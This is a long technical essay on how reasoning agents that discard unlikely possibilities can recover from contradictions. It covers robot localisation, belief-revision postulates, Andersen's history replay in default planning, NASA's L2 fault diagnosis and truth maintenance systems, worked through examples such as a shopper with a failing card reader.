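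How much a false alarm matters depends on what the agent does next. Ortoleva's investor wastes only the effort of comparing her models, since she can pick the old one again. Abandoning Bayes' rule also exposes an agent, in principle, to a Dutch book, which is a series of bets that it would accept one by one but that together guarantee it a loss. *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (Weinstein, 2010) shows that an agent that rarely changes its model can lose only a small amount this way. This is a reason to set a low threshold, but a lower threshold also makes the agent more likely to miss errors.

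An agent that has discarded the truth without noticing is using a model that excludes the truth, so it has less reason to follow Bayes' rule strictly. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024) show in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* that some departures from the rule can do better in such cases.

### Comparing recent evidence with past evidence

Mobile robots face the same problem and have a practical solution. A robot that uses Monte Carlo localisation has a map but doesn't know where on the map it is. It represents its beliefs as a collection of "particles", each a guess at its position and heading. When the robot moves, it moves every particle accordingly. It then takes a sensor reading and weights each particle by how likely that reading would be if that guess were correct. It draws a new collection from the old one, choosing particles in proportion to their weights, so poor guesses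 tend to disappear.

The robot may start with particles all over the building and end up with all of them in one corridor. *Probabilistic robotics* (Thrun, 2005) describes a variant in which the number of particles also falls, to less than 1% of the initial number, once the robot has found its position. If someone then carries the robot to another room, it may have no particles near its true position. Engineers call this the kidnapped robot problem. Because the sensors are noisy, the readings from the new room are unlikely in the corridor but not impossible, so the model never becomes empty.

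The simplest precaution, according to *Monte-Carlo Localization in Gazebo Using a Laser Range Sensor*, is to add a fixed number of random particles at every step, whether or not anything seems wrong. An adaptive version, known as augmented Monte Carlo localisation, adds them only when the robot's recent readings fit worse than its earlier ones did. *Monte Carlo Localization* sets out the calculation. At each step the robot takes the average weight of its particles, w_avg, which plays the part of L_K. It uses this to update two running averages:

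w_slow ← w_slow + α_slow(w_avg − w_slow)

w_fast ← w_fast + α_fast(w_avg − w_fast)

The rate α_fast is much larger than α_slow, so w_fast follows recent readings while w_slow changes little. When the robot draws its new collection of particles, each one has probability max(0, 1 − w_fast / w_slow) of being random.

Suppose the average weight has long been 0.5, the fast and slow rates are 0.1 and 0.01, and the kidnapping reduces the average weight to 0.05. After one poor reading, w_fast is 0.455 and w_slow is 0.4955, so about 8% of the new particles are random. After ten poor readings, about 55% are. A single poor reading should have much less effect than a run of them, given how the silent error builds up.

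This method avoids the false alarm over the 21 reports. A detailed laser scan has a tiny probability at any position, but if scans have always had tiny probabilities, w_fast and w_slow are equally low and their ratio stays near 1. The robot uses the probabilities of its past scans in place of the likelihood it cannot calculate.

Comparing current readings with past ones can mislead the robot, though. A robot that has been lost since it was switched on has no period of good readings for comparison. If a robot stays lost, its long-term average falls too. If the average weight stayed at 0.05 for 500 steps, w_slow would fall to about 0.053, and the share of random particles would drop to 6%. A robot's readings may also fit less well when it moves from a plain corridor into a cluttered room, even if it isn't lost.

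A false alarm can do more harm to a robot than to Ortoleva's investor, because the robot's new guesses replace its old ones. *Sensor resetting localization*, a related method, draws new guesses from the current sensor readings when the robot appears to be lost. *Sensor Resetting Localization for Poorly Modelled Mobile Robots* (2000) introduced the method, and legged robots used it in the RoboCup '99 football competition. *Multi-observation sensor resetting localization with ambiguous landmarks* points out that if a robot's observations are sparse, ambiguous and noisy, the new guesses spread over a wide area, and some may be inconsistent with its earlier observations.

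### When the observation is at fault

A poor fit sets off all these alarms, even when the observation is wrong and the kept set is right. Thrun describes Rhino, a tour-guide robot in the Deutsches Museum Bonn that often had dozens of visitors around it. If visitors stand in a line, the robot's range sensor may register them as a wall. The robot treats successive readings as independent evidence, so it grows increasingly confident that it is beside a wall, although the same people are causing every reading.

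Thrun's remedy is to reject suspect readings before they affect the robot's beliefs. A reading can have four causes: an object on the map, an unexpected object such as a person, a failure to detect anything within range, or random noise. The robot calculates the probability that an unexpected object caused the reading, averaging over the positions it currently considers possible, and rejects the reading if this probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In one comparison, the filter reduced the robot's final error from 19 centimetres to 1 centimetre and raised its certainty in its final position from 0.003 to 0.998. Fox (1999) also found that two methods of filtering gave more accurate positions than accepting every reading.

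The robot judges readings by the positions it already believes in, so if it is lost, the filter may reject the surprising readings that could correct it. Thrun's filter avoids this by rejecting only surprisingly short readings, which works because people can make a measured distance shorter than expected but not longer. Surprisingly long readings can still reveal that the robot is lost. Cameras may offer no such asymmetry. For those cases, Thrun warns that rejecting every surprising reading could make recovery impossible, and suggests limiting the fraction of readings that the robot may treat as corrupted.

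Boutilier and colleagues give a general account of how to weigh the two explanations. They distinguish observing φ from φ being true. An agent that learns φ itself must believe φ, while one that learns only that it has observed φ should consider how plausible φ was beforehand and how often such observations are wrong. In one of their examples, a market researcher asks the same person for his salary in several surveys. She initially thinks he earns $30,000, $40,000 or $50,000, and expects him to exaggerate, either by $20,000 every time or by $10,000 in the first survey and $10,000 more in each later one. When he first answers $60,000, she concludes that he earns $40,000 or $50,000. When he next answers $70,000, she settles on $50,000. Both times she sensibly declines to believe the salary he reports, which violates the AGM postulate of Success.

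If his third answer is $70,000 again, neither pattern of exaggeration fits a salary in her expected range. A researcher who had kept only those possibilities would be left with the empty model, while one who had also kept less plausible ones could still explain his answers, for instance by supposing that he earns $60,000 and began to exaggerate only in the second survey.

Boutilier and colleagues measure surprise with whole-number ranks. The most plausible possibilities have rank 0, more surprising ones have higher ranks, and impossible ones have rank ∞. In the simplest version of their model, how surprising an observation is depends only on the true state of the world, and the agent adds the rank of each observation to the initial rank of each possibility. Suppose the bicycle's owner gives "gone" a rank of 3 and "at the rack" a rank of 0. A report that the bicycle has gone has rank 0 if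 true and rank 1 if false. After one report, the total is 3 for "gone" and 1 for "at the rack", so she still believes that the bicycle is there. After three reports the totals are equal, and after a fourth she believes that it has gone.

They prove that this happens in general if observations are "credible", meaning that an observation of φ is less surprising in every world where φ is true than in any world where it is false. Enough repetitions will then convince the agent of φ, if some sequence of observations could make φ plausible to it. Discarding violates this second condition, because an owner who has discarded "gone" has in effect given it rank ∞.

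Reports can mislead an agent even when people are more likely to report the truth than any particular falsehood. Boutilier and colleagues imagine that people who earn over $100,000 usually leave the salary question blank, while people who earn $90,000 sometimes claim $100,000. Each answer of $100,000 is then evidence for a salary of $90,000. As with the silent error, the strength of the evidence depends on how probable the observation is in one world compared with another.

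Credibility-limited revision deals with doubtful news more simply. In *Credibility-Limited Revision for Epistemic Spaces*, Sauerwald (2024) credits the idea to Hansson, Fermé, Cantwell and Falappa, and sets out six postulates for it from later work by Booth and colleagues. One replaces Success and requires that, after receiving φ, the agent either believes φ or keeps exactly the beliefs it had. Another requires the resulting beliefs to be consistent. A third requires that if the agent would accept a claim, it would also accept anything that follows from that claim.

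An agent cannot rely on these postulates to recover from an empty model. Sauerwald proves that no revision method can satisfy all six if the agent's possible states include inconsistent belief sets. If an agent with inconsistent beliefs receives a contradiction, it must either accept the contradiction or keep its existing beliefs, and it remains inconsistent either way. He therefore proposes an extended set of postulates that allows for inconsistent belief sets.

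The six postulates also permit an agent to become immune to correction. An agent that accepts whatever is compatible with its beliefs and rejects everything else satisfies all six. A discarding agent that followed this policy would never have an empty model, because it would reject any percept that would produce one. The bicycle's owner could look at the empty rack day after day and conclude each time that she was not seeing it correctly.

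Boutilier and colleagues avoid this outcome by having the agent remember every observation, including those it did not believe at the time. An agent that follows the postulates of credibility-limited revision could do the same, since they require only that its beliefs stay unchanged when it rejects something. If Andersen's agent kept rejected percepts in its history, it could notice when they began to agree with one another.

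## Can an agent rebuild its beliefs from a record of its actions and observations?

When an observation contradicts every world that Andersen's agent has kept, the agent still has its starting model, its descriptions of what each action can do, and its history of actions and observations. It replays the history from the starting model, this time discarding fewer possibilities. Deciding where to discard fewer is difficult because the agent may have discarded the true world at the start or after any of its actions.

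### How the agent replays its history

The starting model contains, in order of plausibility, every world the agent had not ruled out before its first action. The agent keeps this model in storage while it works with a much smaller one. A history is a list of pairs (A₁, ρ₁), …, (Aₜ, ρₜ), where Aᵢ is the agent's i-th action and ρᵢ is the percept that followed it.

Write Bⁿ(S) for the restriction of a model S to degree n. (Andersen's full definition also covers groups of agents.) After an action A, the agent forms the product update S ⊗ A and then restricts the result. The two steps together make up a "restriction update":

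S ⊗ⁿ A = Bⁿ(S ⊗ A)

A restriction sequence [n₀, n₁, …, nₜ] lists the degrees the agent uses in a replay. The number n₀ applies to the starting model, and each later number applies after the corresponding action, so a history of two actions needs three numbers. The sequence [0, 0, 0] describes an agent that kept only the most plausible worlds at every point. If the agent normally works at a higher degree, Andersen adds that degree to every number, so each number in the sequence is the count of levels beyond the usual degree. A sequence is consistent if the replay ends with at least one world.

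Many sequences may be consistent, so the agent needs a rule for choosing among them. Andersen compares two sequences from the last number back to the first. The sequence with the smaller number at the first difference comes first. For example, the agent tries [3, 0] before [0, 1] because the last number is smaller. This means it restores unlikely starting worlds, down to the fourth level, before it reconsiders anything it discarded after its first action. The first sequence that works is the "minimal consistent" one, and the model it produces becomes the agent's new model.

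The agent runs in a loop:

1. It restricts its starting model to degree 0 and opens an empty history.
2. It plans with its current model, performs an action and receives a percept.
3. It adds the action and the percept to its history.
4. It updates its current model, restricts it and removes any world that does not fit the percept.
5. If no world is left, it finds the minimal consistent sequence for the whole history and adopts the resulting model.
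6. It returns to step 2.

A full-tracking agent can run the same loop. If its action descriptions are complete and its percepts are accurate, it always has a world left, so it never needs the search in step 5. If a full-tracking agent would have a world left after some history, a discarding agent's search must find a consistent sequence, since the agent can raise every number until it discards nothing. However, the search may still lead it to the wrong world.

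### The record shop, step by step

The shopper at the records fair has no cash, and the seller has warned her that his card reader is unreliable. She doesn't know whether the reader works or whether her account has money in it, so there are four possible worlds. The table lists them from most to least plausible.

| World | Money in the account | Card reader |
|---|---|---|
| r₁ | yes | works |
| r₂ | yes | broken |
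| r₃ | no | works |
| r₄ | no | broken |

At degree 0 she keeps only r₁, so the failed card payment leaves her with the empty model and a history of one action to replay. The sequence [0, 0] has just failed, so she tries [1, 0]. She now starts with r₁ and r₂, and the failed payment rules out r₁. That leaves r₂, so she believes that her account has money and the reader is broken, and she crosses the market to the cash machine.

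The machine gives her nothing. In r₂ it would have given her cash, so she has the empty model again and has to replay two actions. She tries these sequences in order:

| Sequence | Kept at the start | Kept after the card fails | Left after the machine gives no cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0, 0] | r₁ | none | none |
| [1, 0, 0] | r₁, r₂ | r₂ | none |
| [2, 0, 0] | r₁, r₂, r₃ | r₂ | none |
| [3, 0, 0] | r₁, r₂, r₃, r₄ | r₂ | none |
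| [0, 1, 0] | r₁ | none | none |
| [1, 1, 0] | r₁, r₂ | r₂ | none |
| [2, 1, 0] | r₁, r₂, r₃ | r₂, r₃ | r₃ |

The seventh sequence works. After restoring r₃ at the start, she has to keep it through both steps. With [2, 0, 0], she restores r₃ but drops it again as soon as the card fails, because the degree is then 0.

In r₃ the account is empty and the card reader works, so she has given up her belief that the reader is broken, although nobody has looked at it since. She had adopted that belief only to explain the failed payment, and the empty account now explains both failures. If she had merely changed "there is money in the account" to "there is no money in the account" in her current beliefs, she would have ended up in r₄, with an empty account and a broken reader. If a friend offers to lend her a card, it is worth trying in r₃ but not in r₄.

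If she tries the friend's card, which she knows is good, and the reader rejects that too, only r₄ fits. The minimal consistent sequence is then [3, 2, 1, 0]. She has to keep all four worlds at the start and lose one at each failure.

### Restricting before or after the percept

These calculations depart from the printed definition in one respect. The printed definition has the agent restrict its model after the action, before applying the percept. Under [1, 0], the shopper would start with r₁ and r₂ and imagine using the card, which would produce a world in which she has paid and a less plausible one in which she hasn't. Restricting to degree 0 would leave only the first, and the refusal would then remove it, leaving her with the empty model. In Andersen's own example, however, [1, 0] is consistent and leaves her believing the reader is broken.

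The example is correct if the agent applies the percept first and then restricts what is left. The sequences here use that order unless the printed order is mentioned. In the record shop, both orders lead to the same beliefs by different routes. With the printed order, the shopper needs [1, 1] after the card fails and [2, 2, 1] after the machine gives no cash, which is the twenty-seventh sequence in line instead of the seventh.

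The printed order does suit planning. The shopper has no percept to apply while she is still deciding what to do, and restricting right after each imagined action keeps the possibility of a refused card out of her planning tree. A program would therefore benefit from using one operation for planning and another for updating after a percept arrives.

### How long the search can take

If the agent can choose among four levels at each point, a history of t actions has 4ᵗ⁺¹ restriction sequences, which is 64 for two actions and 4,194,304 for ten. If the agent applies the percept first, the last restriction cannot affect whether the sequence is consistent, because it acts on worlds that have survived every percept and always keeps the most plausible of them. The agent can therefore leave the last level at 0, which leaves 16 sequences for two actions and 1,048,576 for ten.

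An agent can save more work by noticing when a sequence fails early. Any sequence that starts with 0 in the record shop fails at the first refusal, whatever its other numbers are. Once the shopper learns this, she can skip a quarter of the sequences, however many actions come afterwards. Different sequences can also produce the same model partway through. After the card fails, [1, 0, 0], [2, 0, 0] and [3, 0, 0] all leave her with r₂ alone, so she only needs to work out what the cash machine would do once.

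An agent can't get these savings just by running through the sequences in order. The first number changes fastest, so sequences with the same beginning are scattered throughout the list. The agent has to store the beginnings that failed, and perhaps the models that the other beginnings produced, which uses some of the memory it was trying to save.

Early failure also helps little when nothing goes wrong until the end. Suppose an agent has performed ten actions, its first nine percepts matched its expectations, and its only mistake was to drop an unlikely outcome of the ninth action. The sequence that restores that outcome has a 1 in the second-to-last place and 0 everywhere else. The agent tries 262,144 other sequences first, and those that match its original expectations fail only at the tenth percept.

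The agent also can't take a shortcut by gradually raising the number of worlds it keeps at every point until something works. Keeping more worlds at one point can make it discard the world it needs at the next, as happens when a pickpocket joins the crowd at the records fair.

### The pickpocket

In the pickpocket version of Andersen's example, the shopper goes straight to the cash machine. The withdrawal has three possible events. She returns with cash if her account has money, and with nothing if it has none. The third and least plausible event is an unnoticed theft, which also requires money in the account. She observes only that the account had money. Then she tries to pay in cash and cannot.

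Andersen adds a failure event to every action, a repair he calls "or-fail". Without it, all 64 sequences fail, because paying in cash has no event that could occur in the world where she was robbed.

After this repair, [0, 0, 0], [1, 0, 0], [2, 0, 0] and [3, 0, 0] still fail. They keep different starting worlds, but after the withdrawal each keeps only the most plausible world, in which she has her cash. The next sequence, [0, 1, 0], starts with r₁ and keeps two worlds after the withdrawal, one in which she has the cash and one in which she has been robbed. The failed payment rules out the world in which she has the cash, so she concludes that somebody stole her money.

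The sequence [1, 1, 0] keeps more possibilities at the start but fails. She begins with r₁ and r₂, which differ only in whether the card reader works. After the withdrawal, the two most plausible levels are "has cash, reader works" and "has cash, reader broken". Keeping the extra possibility about the card reader, which she didn't use, has pushed the true possibility, that she was robbed, down to the third level, so she discards it at degree 1.

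The failure event's precondition should be that none of the other events' preconditions is true. As printed, it is the negation of those preconditions joined by "and", which requires only that at least one of them is false. The two versions are equivalent for paying in cash, which has only one other event. They differ for the card, which has one event for when the payment can succeed and another for when it cannot. Those two preconditions are never true together, so under the printed version the failure event could occur every time she used the card, even with a working reader and money in the account. Andersen's claim that the repair makes no difference to the card payment is correct only under the "none of them" version.

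He uses the repaired actions when the agent replays its history and the original ones when it plans. The repaired actions include a failure event, so an agent can perform them in any circumstances, though they may fail. A planner using them would have to consider paying with cash that the shopper knows she doesn't have.

### Working backwards instead of searching

An agent can sometimes avoid trying sequences one by one. Hunter and Delgrande (2011), in *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations*, translate every observation into a condition on the starting state. For each observation, the agent finds the starting states from which its actions up to that point would have led to what it observed. It then revises its original beliefs by all these conditions together and works out what its actions did from there. In symbols, if κ is the set of states it originally thought possible,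 its corrected starting beliefs are

κ₀ = κ * ⋂ᵢ αᵢ⁻¹(A₁, …, Aᵢ)

where αᵢ is the set of states that fit the i-th observation, αᵢ⁻¹(A₁, …, Aᵢ) is the set of starting states that the first i actions would turn into one of them, and * is an AGM revision operator.

In the record shop, the card could have failed from r₂, r₃ or r₄, and the machine could have given no cash from r₃ or r₄. Only r₃ and r₄ meet both conditions, and r₃ is more plausible, so the shopper reaches the same belief as before with one revision and no search.

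Hunter and Delgrande use a chemical test to explain why an agent should revise its starting beliefs instead of its present ones. The agent has a strip of paper it believes is litmus paper and a beaker that may contain an acid or a base. It dips the paper, expecting it to turn red or blue, but the paper stays white. If the agent revises its present beliefs, the AGM postulates allow it to conclude that it is holding white litmus paper, even though litmus paper would have changed color. If it revises its starting beliefs instead, it concludes that the strip was never litmus paper, because only plain paper would have stayed white, and that it still doesn't know what is in the beaker.

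This method requires the agent to know exactly which actions it performed and what each one does in every state. It also assumes that only the agent's own actions change anything. The record shop example meets these conditions because the starting world determines whether each payment or withdrawal succeeds. The examples of the pickpocket and the coin that might land either way under its cup do not meet them. The agent must also be able to rank all its starting states. Andersen's agent can do this because it stores them.

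Unlike Andersen's agent, which never doubts a percept, Hunter and Delgrande's agent can handle contradictory observations. When no starting state fits all the observations, it discards just enough of them to restore consistency, keeping the more reliable ones where it has a choice. For example, it may treat recent observations as more reliable than old ones.

They use the example of a bird's colour to show that an observation that seems redundant can matter later. An agent believes that a bird is red. It receives a report that the bird is black, then a report that it is red or yellow. Since these reports conflict, the agent drops the older one and goes back to believing that the bird is red. Suppose that between the two it also received a report that the bird was yellow or black. This added nothing at first, since the agent already believed that the bird was black. But once it drops the first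 report, the remaining two together imply that the bird is yellow. An agent that saved space by leaving redundant observations out of its history would wrongly conclude that the bird is red.

### Adding up degrees of surprise

Often an agent has to choose between an unlikely starting state and an unlikely event. Boutilier (1995), in *Generalized Update*, lets it weigh one against the other. Here too he measures surprise with whole-number ranks, starting from 0. An explanation of an observation has a starting world w, an event e and an outcome v, and its rank is the sum

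rank(w) + rank(e, given w) + rank(v, given w and e)

The agent believes whatever is true after the explanations with the lowest total.

In his example, a woman believes that she left her book on the patio (rank 0), though she may have left it inside (rank 1). During the afternoon nothing may happen (rank 0), it may rain (rank 1) or the sprinkler may come on (rank 2). Either rain or the sprinkler would wet the grass, but only rain would wet a book on the patio. She then learns that the grass is wet and the book is dry. Three explanations fit:

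| Where she left the book | What happened | Total rank |
|---|---|---|
| Patio | Sprinkler | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Inside | Rain | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Inside | Sprinkler | 1 + 2 = 3 |

The first two tie, so she no longer has a view on where the book is. If the sprinkler had rank 3, she would conclude that the book had been inside all along.

Andersen's order gives a different answer. We can treat the afternoon as one action, waiting, with the same three events in the same order. The product update compares events before starting worlds, and rain is more plausible than the sprinkler, so a full-tracking agent concludes that it rained and the book was inside, no matter how sure it had been that the book was on the patio.

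If the woman is a discarding agent at degree 0, she concludes instead that the sprinkler was on. She kept only the world with the book on the patio, and from there only the sprinkler could have produced wet grass and a dry book. Her model still contains one world, so it is consistent and she has no reason to replay her history, even though the explanation is far-fetched. She would believe it even if nobody had turned the sprinkler on for years. If she then looks on the patio and finds no book, her model becomes empty and she tries [1, 0, 0]. This restores the possibility that she left the book inside, and she now concludes that it rained.

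The sum gives the most reasonable result of the three because it accounts for how unlikely each part of an explanation is, but it requires ranks that the agent can meaningfully add. With Andersen's order, a designer has less to specify, only that one thing is more plausible than another, but the agent cannot compare one large surprise with two small ones.

Boutilier's agent may also make an observation that no event could have led to from any world. It cannot explain such an observation, and it then believes everything. He suggests that a designer could prevent this by including "miraculous" events that can cause anything. Andersen's failure event serves a similar purpose on a smaller scale, since it explains why an action did nothing.

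### Dating a hidden event

The order in which an agent relaxes its assumptions does not determine which assumption it concludes was false. Suppose the owner leaves her bicycle at the rack on Monday morning and returns on Tuesday evening to find it gone. Her model records the day of any theft, and on either day a theft is less plausible than nothing happening.

A full-tracking agent concludes that the thief came on Monday. The product update compares the latest events first, so it ranks an uneventful Tuesday above an uneventful Monday.

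A discarding agent at degree 0 expects to see the bicycle and ends up with the empty model. Its history has three actions: waiting through Monday, waiting through Tuesday and looking. It tries [0, 1, 0, 0] before [0, 0, 1, 0], so it reconsiders Monday first. This keeps the Monday theft in its model overnight, but on Tuesday the agent restricts the model to degree 0 again. Only the world in which nothing happened on either day remains, so the sequence fails. The agent then tries [0, 0, 1, 0], which keeps the possibility of a Tuesday theft until it looks at the rack, and concludes that the thief came on Tuesday.

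An agent that relaxes its earliest assumptions first can still attribute what it sees to the latest event that would explain it, because an earlier possibility remains only if no later restriction rules it out. Friedman and Halpern find a similar preference in belief update, Katsuno and Mendelzon's theory of how beliefs should change when the world changes. Under this theory, an agent prefers histories in which anything abnormal happens as late as possible, so it always explains observations by recent changes.

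The owner has no evidence for either day. If the thefts have equal ranks and she adds up the ranks for the two days, the two possibilities tie and she suspends judgement. Boutilier develops his rule for a single step and leaves longer sequences open. He points out that the plausibility of a whole sequence may depend on more than the plausibility of its individual steps. If thieves had already been working the street on Monday, a theft on Tuesday would be less surprising.

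### Problems that remain

Replaying its history does not help an agent that has ignored evidence that never contradicted its model. In Andersen's hidden-coin example, the agent that kept only the possibility of heads would still believe the coin landed heads after the hint, even if it replayed its history after every percept. The sequence [0, 0, 0] is consistent with the toss and the hint, so it is the minimal one, and the agent does not consider any others.

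The hint still remains in the history. If the agent later sees tails, it tries [0, 1, 0, 0], which keeps both sides of the coin after the toss. The hint then moves tails to the top, the agent keeps tails, and the last percept confirms it. The agent can therefore use the hint to explain tails after seeing it, although the hint would have been more useful as a warning beforehand.

Andersen presents default planning as work in progress and says its main weakness is the lack of proofs. For his earlier kinds of plan, he defined a formal language and stated which outcomes each kind covers. He has no such language for default plans, and he hasn't shown that a plan from the restricted tree achieves its goal in all the outcomes the agent expects. He considers this soundness proof one of the first things the method needs. The examples illustrate the procedure in small cases but don't establish that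 it works in general.

Default planning is also at best semi-decidable when agents reason about one another's beliefs. If a plan exists, an agent that explores its tree breadth-first, finishing each depth before starting the next, will eventually find it. If no plan exists, the search may never end. Andersen reuses a proof from his earlier work with Thomas Bolander, which turns any computer program into a planning problem that has a solution exactly when the program halts. Since no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program halts, none can tell whether an arbitrary problem of this kind has a solution. He makes all the worlds and events in the problem equally plausible, so that even an agent at degree 0 has nothing to discard and faces the original problem.

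This limit does not apply to the shopper, because she reasons only about money, cash and a card reader. With one agent and finitely many basic facts, there are only finitely many different models once the agent merges worlds in which the same facts hold. A planner that records which models it has explored will eventually run out of new ones, and if it has not found a plan by then, it can report that none exists.

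## What can an agent store in place of the possibilities it discards?

Andersen's agent stores only its starting model and a list of past actions and percepts, so undoing a single mistake can mean trying hundreds of thousands of restriction sequences. A full-tracking agent avoids that search but has to store every world. An agent could instead store something smaller than the worlds it discards but more useful than a list of actions and percepts. Programmers have built several such stores, mostly for programs that diagnose faults or solve puzzles. These stores differ in what prompts the agent to reconsider a discarded possibility and in what it can never recover.

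### Likely histories of a spacecraft

NASA encountered this problem with Livingstone, a program that works out what state a machine is in and how to reconfigure it when something breaks. Williams and Nayak (1996) introduced it in *A Model-Based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems*, and it flew on the Deep Space 1 probe in 1999. Kurien and Nayak (2000) explain in *Back to the Future for Consistency-based Trajectory Tracking* why it has to discard possibilities. A fairly complete spacecraft model has 150 or more components with about four states each, which gives at least 2³⁰⁰ possible states. Livingstone tracks a small number of these, and at each step it moves them forward by the transitions most likely given the latest observation.

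In their example of how this goes wrong, a driver unit passes commands to two valves, and a pump pushes fluid through them. The controller switches the driver on. The driver fails, but no sensor detects this, and a program that keeps only one state keeps the one in which the driver is working. The controller then tells the valves to open and starts the pump. The sensors show pressure at the pump but no flow beyond the valves. In the state the program kept, the valves were open, so the only remaining explanation is that both shut by themselves at the same moment. With ten valves, the program would need ten simultaneous failures to explain the effect of one failed driver. If the model didn't allow valves to shut by themselves, the program would have no state left that fits the sensor readings.

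Kurien and Nayak's replacement, L2, stores the choices that make one history of the machine differ from another. For each component at each step, a variable records whether the component behaved normally or failed in some particular way. A "trajectory" gives a value to every such variable, so it is one complete history. Normal behaviour has rank 0 and failures have higher ranks, like the degrees of surprise in Boutilier's example of the book on the patio, and a trajectory's rank is the sum. L2 works as follows:

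1. It keeps a set of trajectories with the same total rank γ. At first this is the single trajectory in which nothing has failed, so γ is 0.
2. After a command, it extends each trajectory by assuming that every component behaved normally.
3. It checks each trajectory against the new observation. When one does not fit, it records a conflict, which is a set of choices that cannot all be right.
4. If any trajectories survive, it keeps them and waits for the next command.
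5. If none survive, it raises γ by 1, generates every trajectory of that rank that changes at least one choice in each recorded conflict, and returns to step 3.

In the valve example, L2 records two conflicts. The driver and the first valve cannot both have behaved normally, and the same is true of the driver and the second valve. If every failure has rank 1, a failed driver resolves both conflicts with a total rank of 1, while two stuck valves have a total rank of 2. L2 therefore concludes that the driver failed at the start.

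L2 can also revise an earlier diagnosis. Suppose the controller opens only the first valve and there is no flow. L2 diagnoses a stuck valve, because that is more likely than a failed driver. If the second valve then gives no flow either, L2 drops that diagnosis and finds the failed driver instead. Similarly, the shopper at the records fair stopped believing that the card reader was broken once she had reason to think her account was empty.

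Step 2 makes L2 reconsider sooner than Andersen's agent. Andersen's agent returns to its history only when none of the worlds it kept can explain a percept, even with a far-fetched explanation. L2 returns to the past whenever its current trajectories would need another failure to explain a percept. In Boutilier's example, a woman kept only the possibility that her book was on the patio, so she concluded that the sprinkler was on. If she used L2's method and treated the book's location as one more choice, she would also find the equally plausible explanation that it rained and the book was inside.

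Ranks also shorten the search. Andersen's agent had to try 262,144 sequences before it could restore one unlikely outcome of the ninth action out of ten. If each action had one unlikely outcome of rank 1, L2 would check at most ten trajectories at that rank. The designer has to supply ranks that the agent can meaningfully add, but Kurien and Nayak say that engineers can easily judge the relative plausibility of failures even without precise probabilities.

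### What L2 loses, and how fast it runs

Copying the complete Deep Space 1 model would add 4,041 propositions and 13,503 clauses at every step. L2 copies only the parts that a command involves. A component that receives no command stays as it was unless it fails, so one set of variables can cover a long idle period. L2's model of a chemical plant for making rocket fuel on Mars began with 2,933 clauses and grew by an average of 36 per step.

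L2 also deletes old observations. This never excludes the true trajectory, but it can admit what Kurien and Nayak call an "imposter", a trajectory that contradicts a deleted observation. Suppose the bicycle's owner sees her bicycle at the rack on Monday evening, as she expected, and soon deletes the observation. On Tuesday the bicycle is gone, and her candidates now include a theft on Monday morning, although she saw the bicycle that evening. If she had considered a Monday morning theft while she still remembered the sighting, she would have recorded the conflict and kept that record after deleting the observation. L2 can therefore admit an imposter only if it did not consider the relevant choice until after it had deleted the contrary evidence, and later observations may still expose the imposter.

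Kurien and Nayak propose a "horizon", a fixed number of steps beyond which L2 would replace all its old variables with a single variable. Its values would be the few beginnings that looked most likely at the time. This would stop the store from growing, but L2 could never recover the true beginning if it was not among them.

The tests of L2 did not cover the horizon, and L2 kept each observation for one step only. The Martian plant had 59 components, and a run of 33 steps represented about a day's commands. A flow fault became visible at step 27. The first conflict left 28 candidates, of which 20 failed the check and produced 15 further conflicts. L2 recorded these and narrowed the candidates to the eight that explained the fault. The whole diagnosis took 0.19 seconds on a 550 MHz Pentium III. At step 32 an unrelated fault contradicted all eight trajectories, so L2 had to diagnose its entire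 history again. This took only 0.08 seconds, because the conflicts from the first fault were still on record.

In another run the flow fault occurred four times, with repairs in between. For the fourth occurrence, L2 took 174 seconds to generate 2,694 candidates and another 33 seconds to reject all but eight of them. A simpler electrical system showed the same pattern. When one of its devices failed 39 times over 618 steps, the time for each diagnosis grew exponentially with the number of failures. But diagnosing a single failure took too little time to measure, whether it followed 15 normal steps or more than 600.

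L2 therefore needs little computation for a long history with few or unrelated surprises. Related surprises require a great deal, because L2 must find changes that resolve every conflict at once, which is NP-hard. The runs with unrelated faults took less time than Livingstone took to diagnose the flow fault once, but this isn't evidence for the algorithm, because Kurien and Nayak attribute the speed to rewriting the program from Lisp into C++.

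### Reasons and recorded contradictions

The idea of recording conflicts predates L2. In the 1970s Jon Doyle developed the truth maintenance system, a program that stores the reasons for an agent's beliefs. De Kleer (1986) describes how it works in *An Assumption-based TMS*. One part of the agent draws conclusions, and the truth maintenance system records what each conclusion rests on. It marks every sentence as "in" (believed) or "out" (not believed). A reason can depend on some sentences being in and others being out. For example, as long as "the reader is broken" is out, the agent can believe that a card reader works.

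The shopper at the records fair starts with two such assumptions, that her account has money and that the card reader works. When her card payment fails, the two assumptions together lead to a contradiction. Doyle's system traces the contradiction back to them and picks one to reject. If it rejects the assumption that the reader works, it marks "the reader is broken" as in and records the belief that the account has money as the reason. When the cash machine gives her nothing, she gives up that belief too. "The reader is broken" then has no reason, so it goes out, and the assumption that the reader works comes back in. She reaches the same conclusion as Andersen's shopper without replaying anything.

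Computer scientists call this dependency-directed backtracking. The agent returns to a choice that contributed to the contradiction, which may not be its latest choice. De Kleer shows the savings with a contrived puzzle in which three variables can each be 0 or 1, and testing a value means computing an enormous factorial. Trying all eight combinations separately requires 24 factorial computations. Ordinary backtracking, which undoes the latest choice first, requires 14. An agent that records its reasons and contradictions can avoid eight of those 14.

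A contradiction triggers retrieval in Doyle's system, which then replaces one consistent set of beliefs with another. The system cannot hold two sets at once, so it can examine either of the two solutions to de Kleer's puzzle but cannot compare them. It also has no direct way to return to an earlier set of beliefs. The agent can make the system abandon an assumption only by introducing a contradiction, and cannot remove that contradiction afterwards.

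A restored belief may also be missing some of its consequences. Suppose the bicycle's owner briefly considers a theft and concludes that she would have to call the police, but drops the idea before working out how she would get home. If the theft becomes believable again, her records restore only the conclusion about the police. De Kleer notes that the agent must either find the missing conclusions or repeat its earlier work.

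His own system, the assumption-based truth maintenance system or ATMS, holds many sets of beliefs at once. It gives each sentence a label, which lists the smallest sets of assumptions from which the sentence follows. Write M for "the account has money" and R for "the reader works". Before the shopper does anything, her labels include:

- "My card will pay for the records": {M, R}
- "The machine will give me cash": {M}
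- "A friend's good card will pay for the records": {R}

When her card fails, the system records {M, R} as a "nogood", a set of assumptions that cannot all be true, and deletes it from every label. The other two sentences keep their labels, so she can still make plans based on either assumption. When the machine gives no cash, {M} becomes a nogood as well. That leaves {R}, so borrowing a card is still worth trying. To check whether a sentence holds under a given set of assumptions, she only needs to see whether that set contains all the assumptions in one of the sets in the sentence's label.

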